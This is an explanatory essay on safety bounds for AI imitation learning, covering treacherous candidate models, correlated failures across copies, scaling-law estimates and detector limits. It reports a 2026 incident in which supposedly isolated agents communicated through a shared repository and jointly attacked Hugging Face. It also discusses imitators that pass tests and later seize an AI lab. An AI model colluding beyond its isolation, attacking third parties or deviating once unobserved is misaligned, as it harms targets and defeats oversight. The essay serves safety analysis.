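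### A tree of N consultations

Cohen announced the work in a 2021 forum post called *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The title refers to the worry that training may select a model with its own goals, which behaves well until it has a chance to do something else. Such a model is one more wrong candidate on the list. When it departs from what the human would do, its predictions differ from the true candidate's, and the imitator can't take an action that the true candidate rules out.

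Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, asked whether the method could imitate HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question with help from assistants, each of whom is a copy of the same person with assistants of their own. This forms a tree of N consultations, where N may be far larger than any real group of people could carry out. Christiano thought a faithful enough imitation of HCH might be useful for building safe AI, although he doubted that HCH itself would be safe.

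He wanted to limit the probability of a catastrophe to 1 + η times the human's. (He wrote η as ε, but it is unrelated to the per-token error.) For a tree of N consultations, he thought η might have to be as small as 1/N. If each consultation can multiply the probability of some outcome by 1 + η, the whole tree can multiply it by (1 + η)^N. With a million consultations, that factor is about 2.7 if η = 1/N, but about e^100 if η = 0.0001.

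Another commenter asked why he needed such a strong bound. He might not need it for some harms. Suppose one terrible answer anywhere in the tree is the catastrophe, and the human has a tiny chance of giving one at every consultation. An imitator with twice that chance would at most double the expected number of terrible answers. The strong bound matters when the catastrophe depends on a pattern of slightly unusual answers spread over many consultations.

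Christiano expected the number of questions to the human to grow at least as fast as 1/η, and Cohen doubted it could grow more slowly. With η = 1/N, the imitator would then have to ask on the order of N questions, about as many as people would have to answer to work through the whole tree once. Christiano wondered whether a predictor could avoid this by learning from what the human would have done elsewhere in the tree. Cohen didn't understand the idea well enough to call it infeasible.

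Cohen thought his approach could achieve a bound of (1 + η) times the human's risk, but he had not proved it. He was 75% confident that the gap was a weakness of the proof and not of the algorithm. Christiano then asked how much training data would reduce the KL divergence between whole trajectories to a given small number. Cohen replied that his bound on the divergence "won't approach zero", no matter how much data is used.

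The formula in Theorem 4 shows why. Suppose the imitator has watched the human for so long that the truth has almost all the weight, and set w = 1. With two actions and α = 0.01, the limit is still about 420 nats for a single step, and no other α brings it below about 28. But an imitator that is certain of the truth copies it exactly, so its real divergence is zero. In this extreme case, at least, the remaining error comes from the proof. The post says that the bounds "could be made much tighter".

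### How many questions are unavoidable?

Christiano also described a case in which even a better proof wouldn't reduce the number of questions. Suppose there are a million candidate models of a human who always acts the same way in the same situation, and a million decisions, each of which could be catastrophic. At almost every decision, a single wrong candidate disagrees with all the others. At one unknown decision, all the wrong candidates agree on the catastrophic action, and only the true model disagrees. The imitator can't tell this decision from the rest, so it has to ask every time. If the candidates start with equal weight, it asks about 1/w questions. Christiano guessed that w for a real human is probably below 2^(−10^14), in which case asking 1/w questions would be impossible.

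Cohen agreed that the number can be that high in the worst case and said his own bound was worse. But he found that worst case "pretty preposterous", because ordinary observations should eliminate a large share of the wrong candidates at once. If each answer removes half of those remaining, the number of questions is about log₂(1/w), or 10^14 with Christiano's guess. That is still enormous, although much of the evidence could come from recordings of the human. Christiano replied that this fast elimination must end if the list contains competent models with goals of their own, because they would make no mistakes until it mattered.

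A third participant in the thread sketched an algorithm for this case, assuming two possible actions and candidates that always act the same way in the same situation. Let m be an upper limit on the total prior weight of the malign candidates. The algorithm discards candidates as the human's answers refute them. It takes an action if no remaining candidate favours the other one, or if the candidates that favour it outweigh the rest by more than m, a lead that the malign candidates can't produce alone. Otherwise it asks the human.

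Each question removes about half the remaining weight until that weight nears m, which takes about log₂(1/m) questions. After that, each question removes at least one candidate. The algorithm has already discarded any candidate with a prior weight below w, so about m/w questions are enough to remove the rest. If w is one in a trillion and m is one in a billion, the total is roughly 30 + 1,000 questions, compared with a trillion in the worst case. The safety argument relies on several unproved assumptions, including that following any mixture of benign candidates is safe. The same participant pointed out elsewhere in the thread that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action came from a harmless candidate.

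Christiano accepted that the sketch settles the number of questions for a Bayesian predictor and a deterministic human. For a human whose choices vary, he expected about (m/w)², or a million questions in the same example. But he gave a significant probability to m/w being 2^100 or more. He argued that if models are a trillion bits long, it would not be surprising if the intended one needed 100 more bits than a treacherous one. Cohen guessed that the treacherous model would be longer, since it has to compute both what the human would do and when to deviate. Christiano answered that a program can be shorter than one of its own subroutines, for example by first generating the subroutine from a compressed description. They didn't resolve this disagreement, and the number of questions the approach needs depends on it. The amount of computation also grows with m/w, because the system has to run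 all the surviving candidates at every step.

It is also unclear how to apply the method to neural networks, because training usually produces one network, not a weighted list. One suggestion in the thread was to train several networks from different random starting points and ask the human when they disagree. The commenter who had coined the term "inner alignment" objected that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, and probably more so as they get larger, so they might all make the same mistake without disagreeing. An experiment by Menda and colleagues (2019), which Cohen and colleagues mention, gives the idea some support. In it, an imitator deferred to the demonstrator when a group of imitators disagreed enough, and this made it more robust.

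Finally, Christiano asked whether it is always safe to wait for an answer. If many copies of the imitator meet the same unfamiliar situation, they may all stop at the same moment. A human who can answer 487 questions over one long run can't answer a million at once, and copies that don't share what they learn would have to ask separately.

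## What happens over many episodes and many copies?

Copies can fail together, as when they all stop at the same moment, or one at a time, for different reasons. The simplest bound for a whole deployment covers both cases.

### Adding up over episodes

If harm has probability p in each of M episodes, the expected number of harmful episodes is M × p. Expected values add up however the episodes depend on each other. The number of harms is at least 1 whenever there is any harm, so the chance of any harm cannot exceed the expected number:

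chance of at least one harm ≤ M × p.

This is the union bound. If p differs between episodes, the sum of the separate probabilities takes the place of M × p.

With the coupling bound for p, the right side becomes M × p_H + M × T × ε. Since M × T is the total number of tokens, the error term is the same for a thousand short tasks as for one task a thousand times as long. In the running example, the forward KL divergence was K = 0.01 nats per episode and the human never commits the harm, so p ≤ 0.00995. The union bound then reaches 1 at about 100 episodes and is vacuous beyond that. Over a million episodes, the expected number of harms is at most 9,950, which might be acceptable if the harm is a misspelt name. For the union bound to guarantee that the chance of any harm in a million episodes is below 1%, p must be below one in a hundred million.

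Assuming that the episodes are independent would not lower the bound much. When M × p is 1, the union bound is 100%, while the earlier formula for independent episodes, with p in place of p_H, gives about 63%. For any M × p up to 1, the union bound is at most about 1.6 times the value from that formula.

### Ratios stay fixed while divergences add up

Suppose the imitator makes no outcome of an episode more than R times as likely as the human does. The expected number of harms over M episodes is then at most R × M × p_H, which is R times what the human would cause in the same episodes. The factor R doesn't depend on the number of episodes. Per-token ratios multiply within an episode because the harm can depend on every token, but whether an episode is harmful depends only on that episode, so the ratios from other episodes don't affect its bound.

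For the two-sided ratio cap with a baseline of one in a billion, the limit was 2.9 in a billion per episode. Over a million episodes, that allows 0.0029 expected harms, compared with 0.001 for the human. The failure probability δ in advanced composition applies again in each episode, so it must be small compared with 1/M.

A quantilizer that chooses among whole plans with q = 0.1 likewise causes at most ten times the human's expected harms, whether it makes one plan or a million. The warning that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games concerns harms that depend on several episodes at once. If such a harm needs k episodes to go a certain way, the factor can be as large as R^k. Christiano was addressing harms of this kind when he wanted a factor within 1/N of 1 for a tree of N consultations.

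KL divergences add up across independent episodes as they do across tokens, so the total is M × T × κ. In the running example, a million episodes come to 10,000 nats. As before, the bound is tighter if we add the divergences first and convert only the total into a harm bound. Pinsker's inequality allows 0.071 of extra probability of harm per episode, and the sum of these allowances is vacuous after 14 episodes. Applying the inequality once to the total gives a bound that becomes vacuous at 200 episodes. If the human never commits the harm, the limit from the total is 1 − e^(−MK). The formula for independent episodes gives the same limit when p = 1 − e^(−K), so treating the deployment as one long text doesn't change the bound in this case.

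### Independent and shared failures

Suppose p is one in a million and M is one million, so the expected number of harms is one. If the episodes are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one harm but almost no chance of ten. If the failures are fully shared, there is a one-in-a-million chance that every episode goes wrong, and otherwise none does. The middle row below is for episodes that fail in groups of 1,000, for example because everyone in a group works from the same faulty document.

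| Pattern of failure | Chance of any harm | Chance of ten or more | Average number of harms, if any |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 63% | One in 9 million | 1.6 |
| Shared within groups of 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Fully shared | One in a million | One in a million | 1,000,000 |

Which pattern is worse depends on the harm. If a single event is a catastrophe, such as the release of a dangerous pathogen, sharing is an advantage because it lowers the risk from 63% to one in a million. Sharing can be worse for stolen payments, because a bank can refund one or two customers but might not survive a million thefts on the same day.

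Independent failures also give some warning. If one episode in a million goes wrong, a developer who plans to run a billion episodes will probably see the first failures early and can repair the model. If failures are fully shared and the copies run at the same time, all the copies fail together, so the developer has no earlier failure to learn from.

### One training set for all the copies

Once the weights are fixed, copies of one imitator fail independently if they receive unrelated requests and sample their own tokens. Their identical weights don't by themselves make the failures dependent, just as throws of a loaded die are independent of each other if we know how the die is loaded.

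The dependence arises because nobody knows in advance what faults the weights will have. Suppose training has a 1% chance of producing an imitator that does harm in one episode in 10,000, and otherwise produces a harmless one. Before training, p is one in a million. Over a million episodes, there is a 99% chance of no harm and a 1% chance of about 100 harms.

The behaviour-cloning theorem of Foster and colleagues has the same structure, with δ now standing for the chance of an unlucky training set. All the copies come from one training set, so this δ counts only once. If b is the theorem's limit on p for a human who never commits the harm, then

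chance of at least one harm ≤ δ + M × b.

With a billion candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01, b is about 0.005. The chance of harm over ten episodes is then at most 6%, whereas counting δ ten times would give a bound of 15%. But if the training set is unlucky, the theorem gives no limit on the harm rate of any copy. Developers can reduce this risk by choosing a much smaller δ, which raises b only slightly because b depends on δ only through its logarithm. Lowering δ to one in a billion raises b from 0.005 to 0.008.

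If 1,000 firms each trained an imitator on their own demonstrations with δ = 0.01, about ten might have unlucky training sets, and the guarantee would still hold for the other 990. Copies that go on learning after deployment are like these firms, unless they share what they learn, because each has to discover for itself what the human does. If a Bayesian predictor gives the true model of the human a prior weight of one in a billion, its total expected error is at most 20.7 nats. For a thousand copies that learn separately, the combined limit is 20,700 nats.

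For the imitator that asks the human when its models disagree, each separate copy also has its own chance, up to α/w, of dropping the true model. If α/w is 0.001, about one copy in 1,000 may drop it. Copies that pool the human's answers would share a single limit on questions and errors, but they would have up to a 0.1% chance of all dropping the true model together. Pooling also takes time, so if a thousand copies act before the next update arrives, they can all make the same mistake.

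Dependence can also come from the requests. A fraudster who finds a wording that works on one copy can send it to every branch of the bank the same afternoon. The same wording would probably fool only some human clerks.

### Requests that the demonstrations never covered

Suppose developers train an imitator on n = 1 million demonstrations, and its copies then run M = 1 billion episodes. A type of request that appears in one episode in a million has a 37% chance of being absent from the demonstrations, yet it will appear in about M/n = 1,000 deployed episodes. A type ten times rarer has a 90% chance of being absent and will still appear in about 100 deployed episodes.

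Rare kinds of request can be common when taken together. If there are 100,000 such kinds, each making up one episode in ten million, they account for 1% of all episodes. The demonstrations would miss about 90,000 of them, and about 9 million deployed episodes would involve one of the missed kinds.

The imitator may well handle most of these by analogy with requests it has seen. Where it doesn't, its copies repeat the same mistake. In the earlier example of two candidates that differ only on a request with frequency 1/n, there is about an 18% chance that the request is missing from the training data and the learner guesses wrong. If that happens, about 1,000 episodes end with a deleted database, and otherwise none do.

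The ratio M/n also appears when we put M into the behaviour-cloning bound. Unless the training set is unlucky, and again for a human who never commits the harm,

expected number of harms ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ) × M/n.

For the network with a billion 16-bit parameters, the limit is about 22 billion × M/n. Keeping it below one harm in a million episodes would take 2.2 × 10^16 demonstrations, or nearly three million from every person alive. For a list of a billion candidates, the factor falls to about 51. Even then, to keep the limit below one harm, people would have to demonstrate about 51 episodes for every episode the copies run.

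Counting every parameter is too pessimistic because many parameter settings produce almost the same behavior. For example, storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 would double ln|Π| but hardly change what the network can do. Foster and colleagues also analyze a class of linear policies, in which d parameters determine the probabilities of all actions. For this class, the squared Hellinger distance is at most about d/n, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of how many bits each parameter has.

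A trained language model might behave as if its d were far below its parameter count. But with a d of ten million, a limit of this form would still allow on the order of ten million × M/n harms. A smaller d lowers the limit by a constant factor, but the number of demonstrations needed to keep the limit fixed still grows in proportion to the number of deployed episodes. Foster and colleagues' lower bound of order 1/n means that no learner can avoid this growth in general.

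Developers who can't prove a useful limit can try to extrapolate from tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability that a model's answer to a given query would show some undesirable behaviour. If the deployed queries have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and the model samples each answer separately, the chance of at least one bad answer is

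1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_M).

A few queries often contribute much of this risk, so the researchers extrapolated the highest probabilities. In their method, the logarithm of the worst query's probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, if the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10^(−8) and the worst of 1,000 has 10^(−6), the exponent shrinks by a quarter with each tenfold increase. The worst of 100,000 queries should then have a probability of about one in 2,400.

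In a test of forecasting misuse risk, 86% of the forecasts made from 900 queries were within a factor of ten of the true risk at 90,000 queries. The queries asked for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. The method assumes that queries in deployment come from the same source as the test queries, and an attacker who adapts to the model's answers would violate that assumption.

### How similar are the mistakes of different models?

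Copies of one model presumably have more in common than models from different companies, so studies of different models suggest how alike the copies' mistakes might be. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for shared companies and architectures.

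Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms interviews the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants independently at random, about 0.3% would get no interviews. When each firm ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found, among 130 models, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. This held when comparing models of similar ability from different developers. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions by chance, so the researchers used a measure that corrects for this. They caution that they could only study multiple-choice questions.

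Both studies measure errors relative to the correct answer, while the harm bounds concern departures from the human. If most people believe a myth, two perfect imitators will both repeat it, so a shared error can be the result of good imitation. Comparing the models with people would be more informative. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three well-known models, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for members of a human crowd. If all forecasters are equally accurate, averaging a very large number of forecasts whose errors have correlation r is about as good as averaging 1/r independent ones. A large human crowd is then equivalent to between three and ten independent forecasters, and a large crowd of such models to about 1.3.

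Pairwise figures don't determine how often all the models fail at once. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions, and any two of them err independently. If all three err independently, they are all wrong on an eighth of the questions. But the pairwise figures are the same if the number of wrong models is always odd, and then all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions. They are also the same if the number is always even, and then all three are never wrong together.

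Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and found that every model failed on the same 5.2% of them. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, and its confidence interval is 3.0% to 8.1%.

Having several versions of a program can still help when their errors are correlated. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested 48 versions of a missile-defence program, all written by AI agents, on a million inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. A majority vote among three versions still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, although the average would have been below one with independent failures. The study repeated a 1986 experiment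 in which 27 human programmers working from the same specification also produced more joint failures than independence would predict.

A vote among models may do worse than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

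### Harms spread over several copies

Some harms arise only across several episodes. Suppose half of a company's engineers write dates with the day first and half with the month first, and each engineer is consistent. An imitator trained on all of them picks either format with equal probability and keeps to it for the episode. This is perfect imitation, so the distance from the human is zero in each episode. An engineer who does a job in two sittings uses the same format in both, but two copies of the imitator that each do half of the job have a 50% chance of using different formats and corrupting the records.

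Copies of an imitator can also do more harm than humans because they make the same mistakes. Suppose a thief splits a fraudulent transfer between two bank branches, and the theft works only if both approve. Human clerks independently approve 1% of such requests, so both approve in 0.01% of cases. The imitator also approves 1%, because one forged letterhead in a hundred fools it every time and the others never do. If the thief uses the same letterhead at both branches, both copies approve in 1% of cases. This is 100 times the human rate, even though each copy approves no more fraud than a human clerk.

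No bound on a single episode covers these harms. In principle, the coupling argument could treat the whole deployment as one long episode that includes every message between copies. The probability of harm would then be at most the probability of the same harm if the human replaced every copy, plus M × T × ε. But nobody has observed thousands of identical people working at once, so the probability for the human is unknown. A large organisation is a poor substitute, because the differences between its members may prevent the harm. ε would also have to be averaged over the messages that thousands of identical people would write to each other, and no training data contains such messages.

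If a baseline were available, a bound on the total divergence could show that some mass failures are unlikely. Suppose the total reverse KL divergence over a million episodes is 10,000 nats, and the harm is that a million imitator clerks all approve a certain request. If human clerks would each independently approve it 1% of the time, the probability that a million of them all approve it is 10^(−2,000,000). The reverse-KL formula then limits the probability that all the imitators approve it to about 0.2%.

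When copies read each other's output, p can change. The expected number of harms is still the sum of the probabilities for each episode, but tests of isolated copies don't measure those probabilities in a connected system. Suppose each failure causes r further failures on average. If r is below 1, one initial failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − r) failures in total, so r = 0.9 multiplies the expected number of harms by ten. If r is above 1, a single failure can spread through much of the system. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists cascading failures and conformity bias (the tendency of agents to go along with each other) among the main ways such systems fail.

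Copies may also interact when their developers intended to keep them apart. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises, supposedly isolated from each other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared software repository, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Together, they reached milestones they couldn't have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

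These agents were not pure imitators, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident primarily to an internal research prototype. The incident therefore provides little evidence about how often copies of a human would behave this way. But imitators could also have communicated through the repository these agents used, and a calculation that treated the 1,200 episodes as separate would have been wrong.

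## What do measurements of real language models show?

The running example assumed a forward KL divergence of one millionth of a nat per token. In published fits for real language models, the divergence is above 0.1 nats per token, more than 100,000 times as much. At that level, every bound based on the divergence becomes practically vacuous within a few dozen words. Yet language models write whole pages that do no harm, so most of this divergence presumably comes from harmless differences.

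### Splitting the loss in two

A language model's loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the token that the human wrote next. Even a perfect imitator has a positive loss, because people are not fully predictable. The loss is a sum of two parts:

loss per token = unpredictability of human text + κ.

The first part of the loss is the entropy of the text, and κ is the forward KL divergence per token. Developers can measure the loss directly, but they have to estimate the entropy. They can do this by training many models of different sizes, fitting a curve to their losses, and extrapolating to an infinitely large model with unlimited data.

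Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, did this with over 400 models of up to about 16 billion parameters. Their formula has a constant term, which they say "should correspond to the entropy of natural text", plus one term that shrinks as the number of parameters grows and another that shrinks as the amount of training text grows. They also trained a larger model, Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the rounded values in the paper, the two shrinking terms add up to 0.247 nats per token for Chinchilla. Pinsker's inequality, applied once to the total over all tokens, is then vacuous after about eight tokens.

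Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the fit. They recovered the losses from the colours of a published plot and used 240 data points. The original optimiser had stopped too early, and rounding one exponent had biased the predictions further. Their own fit is

loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/(parameters)^0.3478 + 2085.43/(training tokens)^0.3658.

For Chinchilla the last two terms are 0.082 and 0.075, so the gap is 0.157 nats and Pinsker's inequality lasts for about 13 tokens.

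The replication and the unrounded original fit nearly agree on Chinchilla's total loss, at 1.97 and 1.92 nats, but their floors differ by 0.124 nats, which is almost as large as the gap between the loss and the floor. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 for their floor. Moving it by two standard errors either way, with the total loss held fixed, gives a gap of about 0.10 to 0.22 nats.

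Other work suggests that even this range may be too narrow. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that subtracting the floor requires an extremely accurate estimate of it. For six models from the open Pythia family, fitting without a floor changed the scaling exponent by nearly a factor of two. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for alternative fits to four published sets of training runs, including the one from Besiroglu and colleagues. They found fits that match the data at least as well as the standard one, but whose estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss at much larger scales differ by a factor of 14 to 146.

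A newer estimate uses text that the models are unlikely to have seen. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured the losses of 77 public models on web pages from August 2026. They put the floor at 0.317 nats per byte, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334. The 9.7-billion-parameter Delphi models had an average loss of 0.446 nats per byte, which is 0.63 nats per token above the floor at about 4.9 bytes per token. The replication's formula predicts a gap of about 0.33 nats per token for a model of that size trained on the same number of tokens. The unfamiliar text, the different tokenization and the uncertain floor could each explain part of the difference.

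| Estimate | Gap in nats per token | Pinsker's inequality empty after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinchilla, original fit, rounded | 0.247 | 8 tokens |
| Chinchilla, original fit, unrounded | 0.227 | 9 tokens |
| Chinchilla, replication | 0.157 | 13 tokens |
| Delphi, 9.7 billion parameters, 2026 web text | 0.63 (0.55 to 0.92) | 3 tokens |

The sharper limit for a human who never commits the harm, 1 − e^(−K), doesn't help, because with a gap of 0.157 per token it reaches 0.9999998 at 100 tokens. The bound would still hold if Chinchilla deleted a database at one token in seven.

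### What the gap is made of

Some of the gap could come from misplaced confidence, such as a model giving a probability of 90% to words that people write 70% of the time. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested for this with corrections that used a model's predicted probabilities but not the text. When they fitted the corrections on some documents and scored them on others, the loss fell by less than 0.34% across 45 public models. These small gains suggest that most of the gap is information in the text that the models fail to use, though they don't rule out larger errors of confidence that these corrections missed.

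A model can be perfectly calibrated and still miss the information that matters for safety. Suppose the human clerk approves 95% of honest payment requests and no fraudulent ones, and 1% of requests are fraudulent. An imitator that can't tell the two kinds apart approves 94.05% of all requests, which matches the human's overall rate, so it is perfectly calibrated. Its average divergence from the human is only about 0.029 nats per decision, less than a fifth of the estimated gap for Chinchilla, but it approves 94% of the fraudulent requests. Slightly worse prediction of people's adjectives could produce the same divergence.

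Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested something close to the proposal to train several networks from different random starting points and ask the human when they disagree. They measured how much the loss falls when the networks' predictions are pooled, which also measures how much the networks disagree. For networks that differed only in their random seeds, the drop was between 5% and 15% of the gap, using the highest estimate of the floor. The rest of the gap consists of errors the networks share. An imitator that asked for help only when its networks disagreed might therefore miss most of its departures from the human, although an average over all tokens is weak evidence about the few where harm is at stake.

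The commenter who objected to that proposal expected larger networks to behave more alike, which is partly right, since disagreement shrinks with size. But the total gap shrinks faster, so disagreement reveals a larger share of it in larger models. Sharing the early training to save money makes the method much weaker. According to a formula fitted to small models, networks that separate halfway through training disagree about 63% less than fully independent networks.

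In these estimates, the demonstrator is in effect an author drawn at random from the many who wrote the web text, so p_H is the harm rate of that mixture. A bank that wants a model as safe as a careful clerk would need an estimate of the model's divergence from careful clerks.

Today's assistants fit the theory even less well. Developers train them on human ratings and on rewards for completing tasks, so they are no longer pure imitators, and the original model's loss on web text doesn't measure how much they differ from any human. This training can make a system both safer and less humanlike. For example, an assistant that never insults anyone imitates the average web author less accurately than one that sometimes does.

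### Telling human and machine text apart

The KL gap gives only an upper bound on the total variation distance. A large gap might come from a few rare outputs on which the model is badly wrong, as in the missing-mass problem that Chen and colleagues describe. To show that the distance is large, researchers need a test that can tell model text from human text.

Suppose a detector labels a share t of machine texts "machine" and wrongly gives the same label to a share f of human texts. Its balanced accuracy a is the average of its success rates on the two kinds, (t + 1 − f)/2, so t − f = 2a − 1. But "the detector says machine" is an event whose probability differs by t − f between the two sources. Hence

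total variation distance ≥ 2a − 1.

A detector that is right 90% of the time shows that the distance is at least 0.8.

Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used the relation in the other direction, to limit what any detector can do. They measured detectors by the chance that a random machine text gets a higher "machine" score than a random human text. If V is the total variation distance, this chance is at most

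1/2 + V − V²/2.

At a distance of 0.1, no detector can rank the pair correctly more than 59.5% of the time. By the same formula, if a detector ranks the pair correctly 99% of the time, the distance is at least 0.86. The researchers' estimates of the distance fell as language models became more advanced, and they expected detection to become harder.

Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, answered that this pessimism overlooks length. Even if human and machine sentences are close in distribution, the distance between collections of n independent sentences approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. For example, if a detector labels 55% of single texts correctly, taking the majority of its labels for a collection from one source gives the right answer about 84% of the time with 100 texts and 99.9% of the time with 1,000. This growth in distance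 also weakens the harm bounds over long outputs and many episodes.

The loss estimates suggest that a judge who knew both distributions exactly would gain an average of 0.157 nats of evidence per token when distinguishing human text from Chinchilla's. Over 100 tokens, that amounts to odds of about 6.6 million to one in favor of the human. If the evidence is spread fairly evenly over the tokens, the distance between the two distributions over 100 tokens is close to 1. No real judge knows both distributions exactly, so actual detectors can be far weaker than this distance would allow.

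The same applies to judges in Turing tests, who chat with a person and a machine and then decide which is which. If they do no better than chance, their balanced accuracy is 50%, which proves only that the distance is at least zero. The machine may still differ from people in ways the judges didn't look for. For example, a developer can build a watermark into a model's choice of words, which is a statistical pattern that lets software recognise the output. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that a watermark can make the distance from human text large, though readers may notice nothing.

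A machine that judges find more human than real people is also an inaccurate copy of them. If judges picked the machine as the person in 70% of paired chats, someone who reversed their answers would be right 70% of the time. By the formula above, the distance would then be at least 0.23.

Rare harms barely improve a detector's accuracy at telling an imitator from the human. If an imitator behaves exactly like the human except that it steals in one episode in 1,000, the total variation distance between them is 0.001, and the best possible detector has a balanced accuracy of only 50.05%. An engineer who only counted correct labels would need about four million labelled episodes to distinguish that accuracy from guessing, but one who knew to look for theft would have a 95% chance of seeing a case within 3,000 of the imitator's episodes. This limits the argument that a discriminator would easily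 spot an imitator that seized an AI lab. The seizure would be obvious once it happened, but an imitator with a small chance of attempting it could pass a very large number of tests beforehand.

### Does every token carry the same risk of error?

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that models which write one token at a time are bound to fail on long outputs. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and no later token can bring it back. If the errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

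(1 − e)^n.

If each token independently has a 1% chance of making the answer wrong (e = 1%), about 37% of 100-token answers are correct, but only about one in 23,000 answers of 1,000 tokens is. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) calls for rethinking this account of error accumulation, and cites LeCun's talk under the title *Why autoregressive language models are exponentially diverging and doomed*.

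The coupling bound uses the same expression, (1 − ε)^T, but only as a lower limit on how often the human and the imitator agree. That limit holds even if the errors depend on each other. LeCun's version predicts what actually happens, so it needs errors to be equally likely at every token, independent and permanent.

*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) defends the last of these assumptions by arguing that a model can't undo an early error and that gaps in log probability add up along the text, so the distortion in probability grows exponentially. The arithmetic is correct and matches the growth of the ratio cap. But a model that can't delete a mistake can still point it out in the next sentence and start again. A text can also be far more probable under the model than under the human without containing any mistake, as with the model that always wrote "color".

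The estimates for Chinchilla also show why e and ε should be distinguished. A gap of 0.157 nats allows a total variation distance of up to 0.28 per token. If the distance were that large and every departure from the human were a fatal error, only about 4% of answers would reach ten tokens without one. Models routinely write much longer correct answers, so either the distance is well below this limit or most departures are harmless, and probably both.

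### The half-life of an agent

LeCun's formula has a counterpart for agents that work on long tasks. METR measures an agent's 50% time horizon, which is the length, in human working time, of tasks the agent completes with 50% probability. Toby Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that agents have a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent that hasn't yet failed is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. The probability of success would then fall exponentially with task length, and the 50% time horizon would be the agent's half-life.

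If the hazard is constant, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, and the length for 99% success should be about a seventieth of it. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 19-minute tasks 80% of the time, but would reach 99% only on tasks of about 52 seconds.

Later analyses fitted curves in which the hazard can change during a task. In a Weibull curve, the total hazard up to time t is proportional to t^k. The hazard is constant if k = 1, as in Ord's model, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), one such analysis found a k of about 0.37 for humans and 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models. Ord then changed his mind and wrote in 2026 that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

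Zhao shows that success rates at different task lengths can't support this conclusion. Suppose half of all tasks are hard and half are easy, and an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on the hard ones and 100 minutes on the easy ones. The hazard is constant within every task. But the agent gets past the first hour on hardly any of the hard tasks, so most of its later successes are on easy ones, and the average hazard appears to fall from about 3.8% per minute to 0.7%.

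Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard is constant. If a task has a constant hazard of h per minute, one run of t minutes succeeds with probability e^(−ht), and two independent runs both succeed with probability e^(−2ht), the same as one run of a task twice as long. This also holds when averaging over easy and hard tasks, if the mix is the same at every length. So the horizon at which two runs both succeed half the time should be half the ordinary horizon, and for four runs it should be a quarter. A rising hazard makes the reduction smaller, and a falling one makes it larger.

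Merlet Echavarría, whose work Zhao cites, found that the horizon for four successes was shorter by a factor of 2.33 in METR's earlier data and 2.39 in its later data. Both are well below the factor of 4 expected under a constant hazard, which points towards a rising hazard. Zhao analysed pairs of runs on 170 tasks in the earlier data and 228 in the later data, and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. The five strongest models in the earlier data showed clear evidence of a rising hazard, even when Zhao used only pairs from different batches. In the later data, nine of the ten strongest models did so in the main analysis, but none showed a clear rise when Zhao kept only the tasks whose length came from timing people.

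Other effects can look like a rising hazard. Runs of the same task may succeed or fail together because they share software or settings. Longer tasks may also be more than proportionally harder for agents, since a two-hour task isn't necessarily a one-hour task continued for another hour. In that case, the hazard would appear to rise even if failures don't become more likely as a run continues. Zhao points out that telling these explanations apart would require experiments on the same task at several lengths.

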